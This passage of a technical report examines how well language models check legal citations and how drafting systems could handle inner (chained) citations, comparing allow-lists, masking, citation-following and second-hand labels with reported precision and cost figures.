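GPT-5 caught the most errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision), compared with 76.1% of Claude Code's. GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%, and Claude Code's was 68.8%.

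The test set contains 314 errors, so these percentages work out to about 385 false alarms for GPT-5, or roughly one per excerpt, and about 60 for Claude Code, or one for every six excerpts.

Some false alarms happen because CourtListener lacks a real case. The test set has 132 correct citations that its lookup can't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. Liu and colleagues consider these gaps a substantial source of false alarms for weaker models. But by the same estimate, the gaps account for less than a tenth of the false alarms from either Gemini or GPT-5, so more complete databases would remove only a small share of them.

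More than ten of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key after GPT-5 found these errors.

Access to tools can make a weaker checker less useful. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran as an agent with tools, the share of errors it caught rose from 43.5% to 66.9%, but its precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9% and its F1 fell from 32.0% to 27.0%.

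### Precision when few citations are wrong

The same checker has lower precision when fewer of the citations are wrong. Let *p* be the share of citations that are wrong, *R* the share of wrong citations that the checker catches, and *F* its false alarm rate. Then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The table applies this to 1,000 citations. It uses Claude Opus 4.6's results on court opinions, where the model caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and had a false alarm rate of 4.1%.

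| Wrong citations | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73 | 33 | 69% |
| 50 | 18 | 39 | 32% |
| 10 | 4 | 41 | 8% |

The checker performs equally well in all three rows. With ten wrong citations, a lawyer who read only the 45 flagged cases would save a lot of time but miss six of the errors. GPT-5 would catch about six of the ten and raise about 115 false alarms.

LePhantomCite's precision figures are higher than a user could expect on ordinary briefs, because its excerpts contain far more errors than those briefs do. If errors were a tenth as common and the number of false alarms stayed the same, Claude Code's precision would fall from 76% to about 24%, and GPT-5's from 41% to about 6%.

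Better drafting models make this problem worse. In the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited from memory. A checker that caught every invented section but wrongly flagged one real section in 1,000 would raise about five false alarms for that one invention.

Someone can resolve a false alarm about whether a case exists fairly quickly by searching a second database, but a false alarm about whether the case supports a sentence takes longer because someone has to read the opinion.

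### Claims checked against whole opinions

*When Citations Mislead?* supplied the full opinion instead of a single page. Seven models judged 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The opinions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and neither support nor contradict the rest.

The models classified 81% to 97% of the claims correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but it seems to have generated the claims as well, which may have given it an advantage.

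Overall, the seven models judged 4.3% of the contradicted claims to be supported. For claims that the opinion did not settle, the figure was 15.4%, ranging from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models therefore seem better at noticing that a claim conflicts with the text than that the text doesn't address it.

One type of unsettled claim is that the opinion discusses a particular precedent, when in fact the opinion never cites it. Llama classified only 24% of these claims correctly, while the other six models scored 73% to 95%. Searching the opinion for the precedent's name would settle nearly all of these claims. The same search can check the parentheticals that careful writers use for inner citations. If a draft cites *Hughes* as quoting *Haines*, a program only has to search the text of *Hughes* for *Haines*.

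Some of the mistakes again seem to come from models relying on memory. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the number of the traffic law that the defendant broke, but most models marked the claim as supported, apparently using memorized information about what that section covers. Counting this as an error is strict, because the claim is true and the opinion cites the statute. Relying on memory is more dangerous when that memory is wrong or out of date.

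Models may also have done so much worse on wrong pincites because they relied on memory. A claim with a wrong pincite is still true of the case, so a model that remembers the case has a reason to accept it. By contrast, most of the false claims in the New York test were untrue of the case as a whole.

Models also struggle to notice when a claim slightly overstates its source. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 198 pairs of claims on general topics. In each pair, a cited passage supports one claim but not a slightly stronger one. For example, a passage says that men "may have been" more susceptible to a plague, and the stronger claim is that they were. Four models failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2% of the pairs. Telling them to consider how strong a claim the passage justified reduced this to 24.5%.

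Wang and colleagues counted ties as failures, and the models had only a few labels to choose from, so part of the 47.2% comes from models giving both claims the same label. The result is still relevant to law, where a small change in wording can turn a narrow ruling into a broad one. Westlaw's product made this kind of error with the sentencing statute in *Winter Rose Old Rock*.

### Which checks catch a chained citation

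None of these checks looks for chained citations as such. They catch one only if something else is wrong with it, as four examples show:

| Chained citation | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, copied from the *Mata* opinion | Does the case exist? |
| *Banks*, with the volume and page of the 2020 opinion that quotes it | Does the name match the reference? |
| *Banks*, cited for the later rule about legislators' annotations | Does the case support the sentence? |
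| *Haines*, cited accurately | None |

A lookup can settle the first two, while the third requires reading *Banks*.

Even the check for existence can fail if the checker accepts a mention in another document as proof. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, on CourtListener, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and marked the citation as correct. *Walters* is real, and this method prevented false alarms in Liu and colleagues' test. But the fabricated *Varghese* citation would pass the same check because it is printed in *Mata*. An agent that falls back on other documents should report such a case as "cited elsewhere, text not found" instead of verified.

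A small experiment in the appendix of *Is this Citation on Point?* comes close to testing the third row. It replaced the correct citation in each paragraph with a second case discussed inside the first. The first case had either criticised the second or distinguished it (explained why it did not apply). A drafting model that copied the wrong citation from a supplied case could make the same error.

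Most models did fairly well, catching 71% to 100% of the replacements when the first case had distinguished the second, and 68% to 95% when it had criticised it. Every model caught a larger share of these replacements than of the wrong pages in court opinions, although the paper suggests that wrong pages may be easier to detect. The samples are small, with 33 to 37 replacements of each kind, so GPT-5's 73% on criticised cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 85%.

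These replacements may also be easier to catch than typical chained citations, because a case that the first court criticised or distinguished will often contradict the draft's sentence. When the court cited a case with approval, as *Hughes* cited *Haines*, that case is more likely to support something close to the draft's sentence, so a model would have to notice a smaller difference.

Finding an accurate chained citation like *Haines* requires comparing the cases cited in the draft with the list of cases supplied to the model. The comparison doesn't need a language model or the text of *Haines*, but someone has to keep a record of what was in the prompt.

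## Drafting systems that control or follow inner citations

Some systems limit what the model may cite, or open the works that its sources cite. They mostly handle scientific papers, and nobody seems to have published a test of them on legal drafting. One of the most developed systems helps readers trace a claim back through two layers of sources.

### Attribution Gradients

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, describe a prototype that they first released in October 2025. It starts with an answer from OpenSciLM, a RAG system for scientific questions, and works in five steps:

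1. The reader clicks on a cited sentence, and the prototype splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it counts the passages in the answer's sources that support or contradict it. A passage is "first-degree" if the paper provides the evidence itself and "second-degree" if it relies on another work.
3. The reader opens the list and reads the passages.
4. The reader can open the paper at any passage, next to a generated explanation of how the passage bears on the claim.
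5. The reader can expand a second-degree passage to see up to three excerpts from each work it cites.

In legal terms, a second-degree passage contains an inner citation. The sentence in *Hughes* that quotes *Haines* would be such a passage, and expanding it would show the text of *Haines*.

The prototype covered 74.5% of the works cited in second-degree passages. Kambhamettu and colleagues looked up some of these works by hand when the automatic search failed, so the software alone would have covered fewer. They also describe the software as too slow for existing answer engines.

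Fifteen graduate and medical students tested the prototype against a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for a claim, then rewrote the claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the prototype and 2.87 with the chatbot (p = 0.004). Twelve of the students expanded at least one second-degree passage, but the study tested all the features together, so it doesn't show how much the second-degree passages helped.

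The second-degree label was often wrong. An outside judge found that only 46.8% of the supporting passages with that label referred to other sources. Inner citations should be easier for software to find in court opinions because legal citations have a standard format, though the software would still have to work out which sentence each one supports.

The prototype shows readers where a claim came from but doesn't change the answer. A drafting system could also control what the model writes, in at least four ways:

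- allow only the identifiers of supplied documents
- mask inner citations before the model writes
- fetch an inner authority and read it before citing it
- keep the inner citation but mark it as second-hand

### Allowing only supplied documents

The simplest restriction is to give each supplied document an identifier and tell the model to cite nothing else. *ExpertQA* (2023) did this with numbered passages. *ReCite* (2026), which adds references to academic text, has the model reply with a candidate paper's ID or "NONE". PaperQA2, a research assistant for scientific literature, applies the rule to whole answers. Its prompt, printed in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), tells the model to cite only from the supplied context and "only use the valid keys".

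Identifiers could also prevent some fabricated citations. If the model wrote only "[case 2]" and software filled in the name and reporter reference from a database, the model couldn't combine one case's name with another's reference, as it did in *Marrs v. Motorola*. The model would still have to choose the pincite.

Models don't always follow the rule. PaperQA developer jamesbraza (2026) reports in *Add "et al." to invalid citation examples in prompt* that long answers occasionally contain citations like "Deschamps et al. (2004)" next to valid keys. To fix this, the developer added "Author et al. (2023)" to the prompt's examples of invalid citations, but doesn't give a rate or say whether the extra citations came from the supplied papers or the model's memory. A legal drafting system could catch most such citations by searching the draft for anything formatted as a case citation and checking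 it against the list of supplied cases.

A valid identifier doesn't ensure that the source supports the sentence. PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia articles about human genes under the valid-keys rule, and experts found that the citations didn't support 23 of 171 statements (13.5%), compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. For ten of the 23, another source in the article probably supported the statement or the cited source was too broad. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it credited *Hughes* with a sentence from *Matzker*, another supplied case.

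Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested a related restriction on systems in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report. They told the agent that assembles the report to avoid uncited information, and gave it raw source excerpts instead of another agent's notes. These changes produced a modest 5% increase in the share of claims that the cited sources supported. The automated judge behind the study's error analysis agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

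### Masking inner citations

PaperQA, developed by the non-profit FutureHouse, apparently removes inner citations by default, since its August 2025 release notes list a new option to "skip citation stripping from evidence" (FutureHouse, 2025). A model first summarises each retrieved passage separately, and the answer is then written from the summaries. "Evidence" probably refers to these summaries, so the model that summarises a passage may still see its citations.

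Before today's language models existed, Whidby, Zajic and Dorr (2011) observed in *Citation Handling for Improved Summmarization of Scientific Documents* that citations inside source sentences add noise to automatic summaries. They found that handling these citations carefully improved the results.

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks*, checked 40 generated gene articles and found nine errors, one of which arose because the software mistook a paper's reference list for its text. After they switched to a parser that separates the sections of a paper, none of the 23 errors in a later evaluation had this cause. That fix wouldn't help much with court opinions, which usually have their citations in the body of the text.

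Tools for masking legal citations already exist. Hou and colleagues used eyecite, a program that recognises case citations, together with their own rules to remove citation sentences from CLERC's search queries. They checked 1,000 sentences by hand and found that the software had handled 87.8% correctly. At that rate, for about one in eight inner citations, the software would either leave the citation in or remove some of the surrounding text with it.

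They removed citations only to test the search methods, and the models that drafted paragraphs saw the inner citations intact. The search results suggest that masking citations before searching makes the right case harder to find. Keyword search ranked the right case in its top thousand 48.3% of the time when only the target citation was removed from the query, and 43.9% of the time when every case citation was removed. A drafting system should therefore probably search with the citations in place and mask them only in the text it gives the model.

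Summarising passages separately may also help keep sources apart. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sampled sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The agents ran on different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of the gap, a system that summarised *Hughes* and *Matzker* separately would be less likely to credit one court with the other's sentence.

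### Reading the cited work first

PaperQA2 can follow citations before it writes an answer, using a tool that Skarlinski and colleagues call citation traversal:

1. It starts from papers with a passage that a model has scored at least eight out of ten for relevance.
2. It collects the works that those papers cite and the later works that cite them.
3. It drops any work linked to too few of the starting papers. With *n* starting papers, the default minimum is *n*/3, rounded up.
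4. It keeps up to twelve works in each direction, starting with those linked to the most starting papers and breaking ties by how often later works cite them.

In one example, six starting papers cited 463 works, 428 of which appeared in only one of the six. With six starting papers, the default is to keep works cited by at least two of them, which leaves 35. The limit then reduces these to twelve.

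Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 with and without its citation-following tool on multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers. With the tool, PaperQA2 cited the right paper significantly more often (p = 0.022). It also answered more questions correctly, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The tool had no major effect on precision, the share of attempted answers that were right. So following citations helped PaperQA2 find sources, but the test doesn't show that it made its citations more accurate.

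PaperQA2 chooses what to fetch before it writes, and it isn't required to open a work just because the draft mentions it. But a paper gets a valid citation key only after PaperQA2 has retrieved it. If the model follows the rule to use only valid keys, it can cite a work mentioned inside a source only once the system has some of that work's text, so the citation no longer rests only on the source that mentioned it.

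The closest legal equivalent is the citation-checking agent that Liu and colleagues built. It also opens court opinions, but only to check text that someone has already written.

### Marking a citation as second-hand

No drafting system seems to label chained citations in the text it writes. *Attribution Gradients* comes closest, because its second-degree label shows that a source relies on another work.

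*ResearchQA* (2025), a test set of questions drawn from academic survey papers, instead preserves inner citations. The prompt for its initial reference answers tells the model to use only the supplied section of a paper and to keep the relevant citations "exactly the same as in the original content". The answers can therefore cite works the model never received, without indicating this. That may be harmless in a test set, but the same instruction in a legal drafting tool would produce chained citations.

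Lawyers already use the *Indigo Book*'s "quoting" and "citing" parentheticals to show that one case quotes or cites another. Software could add them by searching the supplied cases for every authority that the draft cites but that wasn't itself supplied. This would be more reliable than asking the model where a citation came from. Adding the parentheticals is harder when several supplied cases cite the same authority. For example, *Hughes* and *Estelle* both cite *Haines*, and the parenthetical should name the one that the draft's sentence relies on.

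### The *Haines* citation under each design

GPT-4o cited *Haines* accurately, even though it had not been given the opinion. The table shows what would probably have happened to that citation under each design.

| Design | Result for *Haines* | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only supplied cases | The draft cites *Hughes* instead | The model has text from every case it cites | The original source disappears |
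| Mask inner citations | GPT-4o can't copy *Haines* but may remember it | Bad inner citations can't spread by copying | The model can't tell whose words a passage quotes |
| Fetch and read | The draft cites *Haines* after the system opens it | The system can check the wording and pincite | Extra time, and a database must have the case |
| Mark as second-hand | *Hughes* (quoting *Haines*) | The reader knows which case the model saw | *Haines* remains unread |

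Replacing *Haines* with *Hughes* would do little harm here, because both are Supreme Court decisions. The judge did the same, citing *Hughes* for both the "less stringent standards" rule and the "no set of facts" test. The harm would be greater if the system had supplied only *Matzker*, because a draft restricted to that case would have to cite a Seventh Circuit decision, which carries less weight, for a Supreme Court rule.

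Masking alone would work poorly for *Haines*, which GPT-4o could easily have learned in training. It would be more useful against an obscure or invented case, such as the *Varghese* decision printed in the *Mata* opinion. Masking would also leave the quotation "however inartfully pleaded" in the *Hughes* passage without the name of the case it came from. A system that masked citations would therefore need to keep the original text to restore the source later.

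PaperQA2's filter would probably have kept *Haines*. With all four supplied cases as starting points, at least two must cite a case for the filter to keep it (4/3, rounded up), and both *Hughes* and *Estelle* cite *Haines*. The filter would drop *Maclin* and *French* unless a second supplied case also cites them. It works well for landmark cases but badly for a decisive authority that only one supplied case cites.

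Reading *Haines* would not reveal that the Supreme Court later abandoned the case's "no set of facts" test. A citator is designed to show when a later court has rejected a rule. PaperQA2's tool looks for both earlier and later works, but it ranks them by shared links and citation counts, neither of which shows such a rejection.

None of the designs directly addresses the draft's worse error, the misattribution to *Hughes*. *Hughes* and *Matzker* were both on the list, so an allow-list would accept the citation. Masking only the cases outside the list would leave the *Hughes* citation in the *Matzker* passage. Masking every inner citation might have prevented the mistake, but the passage labels would then need case names, which CLERC's lack.

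### What following every citation would cost

Reading inner authorities gets expensive quickly if a system follows all of them. CLERC's documents average 11.54 citations and 2,279 words. Starting from four whole cases and ignoring overlaps, the number of cases at level *k* is

4 × 11.54ᵏ

| Level | Cases | Words to read |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied cases (*k* = 0) | 4 | 9,000 |
| Cases they cite (*k* = 1) | 46 | 105,000 |
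| Cases those cite (*k* = 2) | 533 | 1.2 million |
| One level further (*k* = 3) | 6,147 | 14 million |

The 46 cases would take roughly 140,000 tokens, at about four tokens for every three words. The 533 cases would take about 1.6 million, which is too many for a million-token context window.

Overlapping citations reduce these totals, but perhaps not by much. When PaperQA2 started from four papers, 90.8% of the works it found had a link to only one of them. If cases overlapped as much, the 46 citations would lead to about 42 different cases. Opinions on one legal question probably overlap more, because they tend to rely on the same landmark cases. On the other hand, the CLERC average includes short, routine decisions. The opinions that other courts cite are probably longer and contain more citations, so the real totals could be higher.

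Letting the model write first and then fetching only the unread cases its draft cites requires much less reading. For the *Cleaves* draft, that means one opinion, *Haines*, instead of 46. A draft that cites five unread cases would require about 11,400 words of reading, roughly a ninth of the 105,000 words for the whole first level.

Reading a fetched case may lead the model to add another one, as *Haines* might by quoting *Conley*. Suppose that each case the system reads adds *r* new cases to the draft on average. If *r* is below one, every unread case in the original draft leads to a total of

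1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

cases to read. With *r* = 0.3, an illustrative figure, the total is about 1.4. Following every citation is like setting *r* to 11.54, so the total keeps growing until the system runs out of new cases.

The cost per case should be manageable. PaperQA2, which Skarlinski and colleagues designed for accuracy without regard to cost, used an average of 14.5 papers per question in 2024, at $1 to $3 per query. A legal drafting system would also incur costs for access to opinions and for a model or a person to judge whether each opinion supports the draft. Checkers make many of their mistakes when judging support.

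Case databases have gaps, so some opinions will be unavailable even if the system needs only a few. For those cases, the system could use the "quoting" or "citing" form and tell the lawyer that nobody has read the cited case yet.
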